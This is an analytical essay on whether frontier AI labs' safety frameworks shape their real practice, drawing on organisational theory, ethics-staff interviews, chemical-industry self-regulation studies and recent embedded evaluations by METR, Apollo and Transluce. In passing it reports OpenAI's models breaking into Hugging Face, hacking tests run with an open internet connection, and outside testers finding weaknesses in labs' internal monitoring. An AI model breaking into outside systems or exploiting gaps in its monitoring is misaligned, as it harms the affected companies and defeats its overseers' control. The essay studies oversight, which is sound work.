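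Frontier labs have the conditions for both faking and muddling. Outsiders can't easily see inside them and make conflicting demands, since some governments want speed, campaigners want a pause and customers want better models. The outcome therefore depends heavily on what managers believe, which outsiders seldom learn. But outsiders can look for clues in where a lab places its safety staff, because a unit inside communications can readily describe safety work but would struggle to change a model.

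### Five ways to respond to pressure

In 1991, the organizational theorist Christine Oliver set out a wider range of responses to institutional pressure, from compliance to active resistance. *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (Winecoff and Watkins, 2022) summarizes her five types. The table adds an example from AI companies for each type where one exists.

| Response | What the organization does | Example |
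|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | Conforms to what others expect | Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a separate framework to comply with SB 53 |
| Compromise | Balances conflicting demands | Anthropic kept some safeguards as firm plans and turned costlier ones into recommendations for the industry |
| Avoidance | Disguises its failure to conform | No confirmed case; xAI's draft framework, mostly placeholders, comes closest |
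| Defiance | Openly rejects the demand | Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice in July 2025 |
| Manipulation | Tries to shape or control the demand | Zuckerberg circulated a draft of the White House accord that Meta later signed |

The xAI example is weak because the company openly called its document a draft. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) examined how companies might obey the letter of the EU's AI Act while working against its purpose. It found little documentation of such conduct so far and relied on precedents from other areas of law. But the Act was still new, and outsiders are unlikely to notice successful avoidance.

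Oliver expected organizations to resist more when the law forces them to conform than when they adopt a norm voluntarily. This partly fits the AI industry, which fought SB 1047 in the same year that many of its leading companies signed the Seoul commitments. But SB 1047 also would have required more of them than the commitments did, which is a simpler explanation.

The five types of response are less helpful for judging intent because Oliver treats each one as a strategy. A lab that misses a deadline could be avoiding a demand, or it could be disorganized.

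Winecoff and Watkins also show how pressure can produce a deliberate gap. They interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at 20 early-stage AI startups. Many considered "AI" a vague buzzword and disliked companies that traded on it, but they knowingly departed from their own scientific standards and used it in their marketing because investors and clients expected it.

### What AI ethics staff describe

Sanna Ali and colleagues' *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) draws on 25 interviews, mostly with current or former responsible-AI staff at technology companies. These staff try to make products fairer and less harmful. They generally found product teams friendly and willing to help, but three obstacles kept many of their recommendations from being carried out.

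The first was the launch schedule. Leaders set the dates, and product managers controlled the time and money. Teams often consulted ethics staff only after training a model, when any major change would delay the launch. One former employee recalled pressure to get the product out but no hostility from product teams.

Performance metrics were another obstacle. Companies judged teams on metrics such as revenue and monthly users, while the benefit of preventing harm was hard to measure. One intern had to show that a company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by slowing it down, and never saw evidence strong enough to do so. When ethics staff recommended tools for measuring fairness, engineers asked what score they had to reach, and often there was no agreed answer.

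Companies also reorganized often. The same intern had three bosses in three months. Ethics staff had little formal authority and depended on personal relationships, so each reorganization could undo months of work.

Ali and colleagues argue that "ethics washing" is too simple an explanation, because ethics staff did sometimes change products. Their evidence is better explained by pressure and poor coordination. Of six product managers who answered a separate inquiry, only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. But the study contains little direct evidence of what top executives intended, and Ali and colleagues suggest that leaders' lack of support may reflect a role that was symbolic from the start. Executives could have created the teams for show even if the staff worked sincerely.

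Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer's *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) reached similar conclusions from interviews with 26 AI ethics professionals in the United States between February and July 2023. The interviewees worked at five companies that sold mainly to businesses and three that ran social media platforms.

One participant's team had its own engineers, designers and product managers but no product, so it had to find other teams to work with. Those teams often cooperated only if they had spare time or a personal interest in ethics. An applied scientist described joining recent projects at different stages, with different resources and access to information each time.

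Ethics staff had more success when they presented a problem as a matter of legal compliance or product quality. Concerns that fitted neither description were harder to pursue, which is why Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics". This suggests that companies support ethics work selectively, acting on the part of an ethics policy that also serves another business purpose.

Both studies concern responsible-AI work before 2025, not frontier safety teams. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* is newer, but it studied product managers. Frontier safety staff often have a written role in release decisions, which many of the ethics staff lacked. Executives also find it harder to dismiss severe risks as someone else's problem. The interviews give mainly one side of each dispute, so they may leave out a product manager's good reason for rejecting a recommendation.

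Some of the same obstacles appear at OpenAI. According to The Next Web, OpenAI has closed three safety teams since 2024: Superalignment in May 2024, AGI Readiness that October, and Mission Alignment in February 2026, 16 months after it was formed. In summer 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, who reports to the chief research officer, Mark Chen. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, a newsletter article, quotes a memo in which Chen wrote that "release cycles have come down greatly" and that demands on safety were increasing.

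Placing safety staff within research could make it easier for research managers to overrule them, but it could also bring them in earlier, which many of the ethics staff wanted. Either way, it differs from the arrangement at the multinationals that were faking, where responsibility units dealt mainly with the public.

### Testimony from people who left

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in autumn 2026 after three and a half years. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), so he knew the company's formal structure firsthand. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI's culture was broken and that it rushed from launch to launch without taking enough care. He wanted rigour closer to that of a nuclear plant.

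Robinson's main criticism, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), was that OpenAI proceeds by trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures" that grow with the models' abilities. Robinson is not accusing OpenAI of faking, since the company openly calls its method "iterative deployment" and defends it. If Robinson is right, OpenAI's leaders sincerely follow a method that cannot deliver enough safety, which is closer to means-ends decoupling than to a broken promise.

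OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) reports that the company had delayed a model release over safety concerns. The delay shows that safety concerns sometimes override launch schedules, though a company can delay one launch and still rush most of the others.

Earlier testimony partly supports the same reading. Jan Leike complained that OpenAI put products before safety, which also concerned priorities rather than deception (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what researchers could publish about risks. His account is closer to the pattern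 among the multinationals that were faking, but it concerns publications rather than tests or releases. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage that produces the underlying model. He said that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" (Hopkins, 2026, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

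Hubinger was speaking for himself, not giving an official reply. His agreement is still useful evidence because he had stayed and, unlike Coxon, had no resignation to justify. Concealment is also a poor explanation for this disagreement, since a senior employee admitted the problem in public. But Coxon's charge was about the race as a whole, so it does not establish that Anthropic ignored any particular safety policy.

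People who resign in protest are not a fair sample of staff. Those who leave for a better salary rarely write publicly that their employer's safety tests were adequate. If only 1% of a 2,000-person company thought the culture was broken, there would be 20 potential critics, enough for years of alarming resignations. One critic also cannot speak for the rest. Kokotajlo told Fortune only that he suspected other departing safety researchers shared his views.

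The silence of those who stay is just as hard to interpret. They may be satisfied, they may think they can do more good inside the company, or they may be afraid. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. More recently, Bot Mutiny noted reports that the company had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Even if the dismissals were justified, they may have made other staff more cautious.

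Researchers face the same problem. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. The people who agreed may have been unusually frustrated, or those who refused may have had the most worrying accounts to give.

Testimony is therefore more useful for learning how gaps arise than for estimating how common they are. It deserves the most weight when the witness was in a position to know and gives a fact that others can check, such as a refused request for computing power. Robinson was well placed to describe how OpenAI prepared its launches, but neither he nor Coxon could know for certain what executives privately intended.

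### Which explanation fits which gap

Poor coordination best explains why Anthropic and Irregular left an internet connection open in their hacking tests. The two companies misunderstood each other, and neither had anything to gain from letting models attack real businesses.

Pressure best explains the daily obstacles that ethics staff describe and Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause. It probably also contributed to Anthropic's choice between the two versions of Mythos 5, though the evidence at the time was weak enough that an honest mistake may explain the choice as much as pressure does.

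xAI's breach of its limit on lying was a deliberate exception, but this does not prove that the company adopted the limit for show. Its leaders could have meant the rule in general and still decided that it should not apply to a model for programmers.

In other cases, it is unclear whether the gap was deliberate. Leaders themselves reportedly refused the Superalignment team's requests, which makes poor coordination an unlikely explanation, but they may have meant the pledge when they made it. Google's conflicting answers about Deep Think could mean that a spokesperson was misleading the public or did not know which model the company had released.

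No public evidence shows that a leading lab adopted a safety structure intending to ignore it. But such evidence would mostly be in private emails, minutes and budgets, so its absence is only weak evidence of good faith. A lab's response after someone points out a gap is easier to observe. OpenAI may have failed to publish risk tiers for three releases because nobody was responsible for a new document. That explanation becomes much less plausible if OpenAI keeps omitting the tiers now that a watchdog has publicly complained.

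## When a formal structure comes to govern practice

Recoupling is the process by which a formal structure once detached from practice comes to govern it, as when an organization begins to follow a policy it has ignored for years. It can happen because specialists hired for show take the job seriously, a named person becomes responsible for the result, outsiders inspect the work, or the organization becomes legally liable for its promises.

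Recoupling can be unpleasant. Tim Hallett's *The Myth Incarnate* (2010) describes an American elementary school whose new principal began enforcing accountability rules that teachers had been able to ignore. The teachers lost routines they relied on, and the school fell into turmoil.

A formal structure that governs practice can also fail to help. *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?*, by Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen, describes a development charity whose British head office began counting the people its projects benefited, because donors wanted evidence that it used their money well. Staff in Asia took the count seriously, repeating projects that added beneficiaries and avoiding advocacy, whose effects are hard to count. The number of toilets rose, but there was hardly any evidence that people's health improved. The staff followed the policy but lost sight of its goal, which is an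 example of means-ends decoupling. A lab that starts to follow its safety framework could make the same mistake.

### Specialists hired for show

András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) traces how a government agency in a post-communist country changed over several years. The agency had officially adopted a budgeting system based on formal rules, but its managers, whose outlook dated from the communist period, still allocated money at their own discretion. To keep up appearances, the agency hired specialists who could operate the system. These specialists believed in it, and as their numbers and influence grew, the system came to determine the real budgets.

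If AI labs work the same way, a safety framework adopted partly for reputation will gain influence as safety specialists are promoted into positions where they decide on releases. Labs do hire people who care about safety, since few others know how to run the tests. But promotion takes time, and OpenAI's Superalignment and Mission Alignment teams each lasted less than a year and a half. AI researchers can also find other jobs easily, so the most committed may resign instead of waiting. And one agency is too small a sample to show how often a ceremonial structure comes to govern practice, even in government.

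### Someone who answers for the result

In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) studied a much larger sample of 708 private American workplaces from 1971 to 2002. They used the reports that employers file with the federal government on the race and sex of their staff, and surveyed the employers about when they had adopted each of seven diversity measures, such as training, mentoring and committees. They could then estimate how the make-up of management changed after a workplace adopted each measure.

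The broadest gains followed measures that made someone responsible for diversity, such as a committee or full-time staff. After a workplace set up a diversity committee, the odds that a manager was a white woman rose by 19%, a black woman by 27% and a black man by 12%. These gains are small in absolute terms, since a 27% rise in the odds would take a group from 2% of managers to about 2.5%. Diversity training brought no general improvement, and the odds for black men fell by 7%. Training and mentoring worked better in workplaces that had also made someone responsible for diversity.

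The study compares each workplace with its own past, so lasting differences between employers cannot explain the results. An employer may still have appointed a committee just when its leaders had begun to care more, which is harder to rule out.

For labs, the study suggests that an officer or committee responsible for a definite result, such as finishing every test before release, will do more than training courses or statements of principle. Nobody can yet test this properly. Only Anthropic has documented such an officer in detail, so researchers can't separate any effect of the post from everything else about the company. Prevented catastrophes are also harder to count than managers, so researchers could instead count intermediate results, such as how many days a lab takes to fix a weakness in its monitoring.

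### Promises that a regulator watches

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines when companies that promise to police themselves actually do so, using data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. The Environmental Protection Agency offered to reduce penalties for companies that looked for, reported and corrected their own violations. Only some of the facilities that took up this offer then improved their compliance.

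Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments to self-regulate if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were also more likely to follow through if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to do so. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

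This suggests that safety frameworks will constrain behavior most when a regulator inspects all the competing labs, and that voluntary promises will have the least effect at the labs with the worst records. It also suggests that companies may not keep promises they make under threat.

Air pollution is easier to inspect, however, because inspectors had many similar facilities to compare and harms they could measure. There are only a few frontier labs, their models change within months, and the worst harms have not happened. SB 53 also provides no systematic inspections, so American labs lack the condition that mattered most in the study, and outside assessors are the nearest substitute.

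### Assessors inside the labs

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) explains that outside evaluators had mostly tested AI models through external interfaces. They learned little this way about how a lab monitored the models its own staff used. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices, but they could not query the model involved. METR's *Updates* also records a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring, published in October, that found more weaknesses.

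In September, Dario Amodei and then Sam Altman promised outside evaluators employee-like access. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive this access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its four assessors. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those of the two OpenAI assessors that have published the most detail.

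| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| What it may see | Nearly everything Anthropic's own risk team can use | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A few models and their raw reasoning, selected alignment tests and past transcripts |
| Who may redact | Anthropic | OpenAI, on request, if information is confidential | OpenAI, on request, if information is not public |
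| Limits on publication | Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI must confirm what staff say, unless Apollo can establish it independently | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| How it could end | Anthropic could withdraw access | The pilot expires | The pilot expires, with a follow-up planned for early 2027 |

OpenAI may also ask its assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company's September principles for outside assessments included time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A short delay is reasonable if a report would show attackers how to get past a safeguard, but a delay without a firm limit could keep bad news out of the public debate until after a release.

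METR's planned work at OpenAI is narrower than its work at Anthropic. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, setting its own priorities within an agreed scope. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

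OpenAI's terms fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to staff. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with bad news about a manager might well stay silent. OpenAI replied in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

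Some of the terms do protect the assessors. OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will publish which access requests the company refused. It will also give its full, unredacted findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. The committee will therefore have information that management does not control, although management still decides what Transluce may examine.

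No law requires either company to host these assessors. Charnock and colleagues compare them to the on-site inspectors of nuclear plants, banks and meat producers, but those inspectors have a legal right of access. Anthropic could not send METR away without breaking a public promise, while OpenAI could simply let its pilots lapse.

### METR's findings at Anthropic

In its first large assessment under the new kind of access, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If models can do much of the work of building better models, progress could become too fast for safety work to keep up. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks,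 computing power, headcount and AI use.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate rests mainly on an index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When METR included other developers' models in the analysis, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

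Anthropic had been more cautious in its August Risk Report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company wrote that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic was less confident in the private version. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just below two and that it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

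On 5 November, METR said the public report understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

These figures do not all measure the same thing. Anthropic's figure compares the pace of its research with what the pace would be without AI, while METR's headline estimate compares recent progress with earlier progress, whatever the cause. A lab could double its pace partly by buying more computers. METR's criticism is therefore stronger where it contrasts the two versions of Anthropic's own report, because readers of the public version could not see how close the company's estimate was to two.

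On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold applies if the company observes or expects such a speed-up. Anthropic said it was relying on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". METR went further and thought that existing models might already have crossed a threshold in July.

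METR may have influenced this decision, though the dates alone cannot establish that. Its staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, and Anthropic had reviewed their findings for redactions before publication. But Anthropic had already considered a figure above two plausible in August, and three more months of progress could have persuaded it without METR. A company about to sell shares also has its own reason to disclose such a judgement, because investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus.

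### Real inspection or ceremony

METR's work at Anthropic went much deeper than the ceremonial school inspections that Meyer and Rowan describe. Its staff studied internal data, questioned the people who produced it and publicly disagreed with the company on a sensitive subject.

This had happened before, in May, when METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk. METR objected, among other things, to a staff survey with a small sample and badly framed questions. Anthropic gave METR more access afterwards. A company that wanted a ceremonial inspection would probably have looked for a more lenient inspector, though a few critical reports may also make its openness more convincing.

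The terms had also improved over the year. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies decided what non-public information METR could disclose. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October, Anthropic still had the right to veto publication under an agreement that predated the new access, but it did not use that right and made no redactions.

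The public side of the November assessment is weaker. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster, which is plausible and would itself be a safety concern. METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even so, outsiders now have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, so Meyer and Rowan's logic of confidence still applies, although METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer.

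METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models. It had also raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August, so it does not need the labs' money. But it still relies on the labs for access, and a lab that dislikes an assessor's conclusions can give the next assessor less access.

Evaluations depend on more than access. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, pointed to the evaluators' expertise and to tests that others can repeat, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such assessments "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on real decisions. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend that a lab publish which recommendations it will adopt and report its progress.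 Even a real inspection would not recouple formal structure and practice if it found faults and the lab changed nothing.

At Anthropic, the inspection has so far been real, but there is little public evidence that it has changed how the company builds or releases models. It is too early to say whether inspection by OpenAI's new assessors will be real, since Transluce's pilot was only due to start in early December. The approved staff lists and narrow scopes could make their work ceremonial, but outsiders had already found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring under more limited arrangements. The auditors required by the White House accord have not yet reported.

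### Legal liability so far

A company that breaks a voluntary promise risks embarrassment, while one covered by SB 53 can be fined for not following its own framework. No company is known to have been penalized under SB 53 so far, including over GPT-5.3-Codex or the Hugging Face break-in. No frontier lab is known to have been fined under the EU's rules for general-purpose models either.

The law has had a clearer effect on documents, as Anthropic's thin legal framework shows. This weakness is predictable when companies are liable for their own promises, because they can reduce their liability by promising less. A legislature can limit this by specifying what a framework must contain, which the EU's Code does in more detail than SB 53.

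Illinois's S.B. 315 would combine liability with inspection. It requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the law's rules on frameworks. Facebook's 2019 privacy settlement also combined the two, and the regulator was able to use the outside assessor's findings.

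## What a lab's structure tells an outsider about its practice

Customers, investors, journalists and job applicants usually can't check whether a lab's staff follow its safety framework, though a regulator with legal powers or an assessor working inside the lab can. They have to judge how careful the lab is from the framework itself, the names of some teams and committees, and perhaps a list of outside reviewers.

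### The sceptical argument

Isomorphism and decoupling together suggest that such outsiders can learn very little. The argument has four premises:

1. Careful and careless labs face the same pressure to adopt a certain structure.
2. Both therefore adopt it.
3. A feature that is equally common among careful and careless labs cannot tell an outsider which kind a lab is.
4. Outsiders see mostly features of this kind.

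It follows that a lab's visible structure reveals little about its practice.

Here, a careful lab is one whose staff run the important safety tests and act on the results. Real labs are harder to sort, since one may be careful about biological weapons and careless about cyberattacks, but two groups are enough to examine the argument. The first two premises follow from Meyer and Rowan's claim that the expected structures bring legitimacy whether or not they work. A careless lab can therefore gain as much from a framework as a careful one.

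The third premise applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. An outsider who sees that a lab has a framework should multiply the odds that the lab is careful by the share of careful labs that have a framework divided by the share of careless labs that have one.

Suppose there are 100 careful labs and 100 careless ones, so an outsider who knows nothing else about a lab gives it even odds of being careful. All the numbers here are invented. At first, labs face little pressure to have a framework, and 60% of careful labs and 15% of careless labs publish one. Later, governments and customers come to expect one, and the shares rise to 95% and 90%.

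| | Careful labs with a framework | Careless labs with a framework | Chance that a lab with one is careful | Chance that a lab without one is careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little pressure | 60 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 80% | 32% |
| Strong pressure | 95 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 51% | 33% |

In the early period the ratio is 60 to 15, or 4, so seeing a framework raises even odds to 4 to 1, and the chance from 50% to 80%. In the later period the ratio is only about 1.06, so the chance rises to about 51%.

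The absence of a framework is still informative. Under strong pressure, 5 careful labs and 10 careless ones have no framework, so a lab without one has about a 33% chance of being careful, almost the same as before. But this helps outsiders less often, because only 15 of the 200 labs now lack a framework, down from 125.

More structures of the same kind add little evidence that a lab is careful. Suppose a lab with a framework also has a safety team, a board committee and an outside auditor, and each of these is as common in each group as frameworks are in the later period. Even if the four were independent within each group, the chance that the lab is careful would rise only to about 55%. But a single law or accord often calls for several of them at once, so the fourth probably adds less than the first.

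### A test in the chemical industry

Nobody has a measure of safety practice that covers all AI labs, so the argument is hard to test on them directly. The American chemical industry has had something closer to such a measure since 1987, when the Environmental Protection Agency began collecting yearly reports of toxic emissions from individual factories.

In 1989 the chemical industry's main trade association created Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes, and made it a condition of membership. The industry needed legitimacy after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

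The six codes contained more than 100 management practices. They required companies to keep reducing their pollution but did not specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress, its chief executive signed the assessment, and no outsider had to verify it. In its first decade the association did not expel any member for falling short.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. For each year, they estimated the normal emissions for a facility of a given size and line of business, and scored every facility by how far it was above or below that level. They counted a firm as improving if its average score fell from one year to the next.

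Companies that polluted more than expected for their size and sector were more likely to be members in 1990. Over the next six years, members improved more slowly than non-members in the main statistical model. A stricter model removes lasting differences between companies, so its estimate depends only on those that joined or left during the period. The gap was not statistically significant in that model, and King and Lenox describe the evidence for slower improvement as weak. They are more confident that members did not improve faster.

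An outsider who took membership as a sign that a company was clean would therefore have been misled. King and Lenox suggest two reasons why a heavily polluting company might join: it had more to learn from other members, and membership offered some protection if it was later accused of negligence. They also describe a shared standard as a possible "smoke screen". Outsiders could learn something from the slightly different ways companies would respond to public pressure on their own, but a common code removes many of those differences.

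The case does not match the argument exactly, because most firms never joined. Only 130 were members in 1990. But a rare structure can still be uninformative, because Bayes' rule depends on the ratio of the rates at which careful and careless companies adopt it. If 9% of each group join a programme, an outsider can't use membership to tell which kind a company is.

King and Lenox also did not show that members ignored the codes. A company could carry out every listed practice and still cut its pollution slowly, because the codes set no target. The study's models explain only a small part of the variation in how fast firms improved, and members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more accurately.

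### What later studies found

In an early version of *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger raised a more basic problem, which was that companies chose whether to join. If those that found it hardest to cut pollution joined to get help, the programme would look less effective than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also distrusted the factories' reports of yearly changes in output, which King and Lenox had used to estimate factory size. A factory whose output fell by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

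In the published version of *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and corrected for companies' choice to join. They estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. In the early version, which used fewer plants and mainly measured air pollution per employee, they found no significant difference in most models. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but they did not find in either version that the programme reduced pollution on average.

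Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that participation prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3%. When they instead matched participants with similar non-participants, they found a much smaller but still worthwhile reduction of 0.66 per 100 plants. One plausible reason for the contrast with pollution is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while other people bear most of the harm from its emissions. If the same is true of AI, a safety framework may do more to prevent theft of a lab's models than to prevent harms that fall mainly on people outside the lab.

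These estimates measure the effect of joining on a plant, setting aside the differences between companies that joined and companies that did not. But an outsider wants to know how members compare with non-members, with those differences included. Responsible Care could have made dangerous plants safer and still left members with more accidents than non-members.

The programme later became stricter. By 2002 it had replaced its codes with a new management system and added a security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 it required members to obtain outside certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no average effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification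 on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years.

Neither result proves that certification was useless, since a study can miss a small effect. But both give reason to doubt that the auditors required by the White House accord can settle whether a lab is careful. Certification provides only evaluation, whereas King argues in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes have both impartial evaluation and someone who can discipline members, such as a regulator or a campaign group.

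### How well the premises hold for AI labs

Labs face different pressures. SB 53 applies only above a certain revenue, and Chinese developers answer to a different government. Outsiders can learn more from a framework that a company published without pressure from a law, summit or large customer than from one that a company had no choice but to publish.

But they also need to know which kind of company feels the pressure most. In the chemical industry, the heaviest polluters had extra reasons to join. *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) found a different pattern among 132 American electricity companies, 83 of which joined a voluntary programme to reduce greenhouse gas emissions between 1995 and 2000. Each company that joined set its own commitment and faced no penalty for missing it.

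Sixty-two utilities joined at the launch and 21 joined later. The early joiners tended to spend more on dealing with regulators, to have already invested more in pollution controls, and to operate in states whose members of Congress voted for environmental laws. They later cut their emissions more than utilities that never joined. The late joiners did not, and participants as a whole cut theirs no more than utilities that never joined.

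An outsider could learn something about a utility's emissions from when it joined, but not from membership alone. In the study, the utilities under the most political pressure made the most real effort, which counts against the assumption that pressure leads mainly to symbolic compliance. Delmas and Montes-Sancho suggest that regulators and campaigners were more likely to check on these utilities.

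Early adoption may similarly count in favour of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although three companies are too few to establish this. Adopting a framework in 2023 or 2024 is also weak evidence about practice in late 2026, because all three have since rewritten their policies. For companies that published later, having a framework is still, on its own, little evidence about practice.

Some labs have not adopted the structure. Mistral promised a framework and failed to publish it, which is some evidence that it is less careful, as in the example with invented numbers. The lack of a framework is much weaker evidence about DeepSeek, since careful Chinese labs may have none simply because nobody they depend on expects one. A missing framework is most informative when the lab's closest peers are under the same pressure and all have one.

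A feature that is equally common in both groups doesn't help outsiders tell the groups apart. This is harder to dispute because it is arithmetic, but it applies to only one feature at a time. Labs that all have a framework still differ in what they put in it, as SaferAI's scores show. A lab that names who can block a release tells outsiders more than one that promises "appropriate oversight".

Details about a lab's safety structure help an outsider judge its practice only if a careless lab would be reluctant to copy them. Any company can add a sentence about internal audit, but fewer will promise to publish an auditor's findings unedited. Many details are also too vague to hold a company to. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often using words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. They conclude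 that the frameworks may work better as tools for a company's own planning than as a way for outsiders to hold it to account.

A precise rule makes a breach easier to discover, as happened with xAI's limit on lying, though it does not guarantee good practice. A specific promise may therefore be most useful after publication, once outsiders can compare it with what the lab does.

A structure can also change a lab's practice, whatever the reason for adopting it. In the example with invented numbers, careless labs stayed careless. Suppose instead that adopting a framework makes 30 of the 90 careless adopters careful, because it brings in specialists or gives a regulator something to enforce. Then 125 of the 185 labs with a framework are careful, or 68% instead of 51%. The fall in chemical accidents makes such an effect believable, as do the improved results from diversity committees and in closely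 watched factories.

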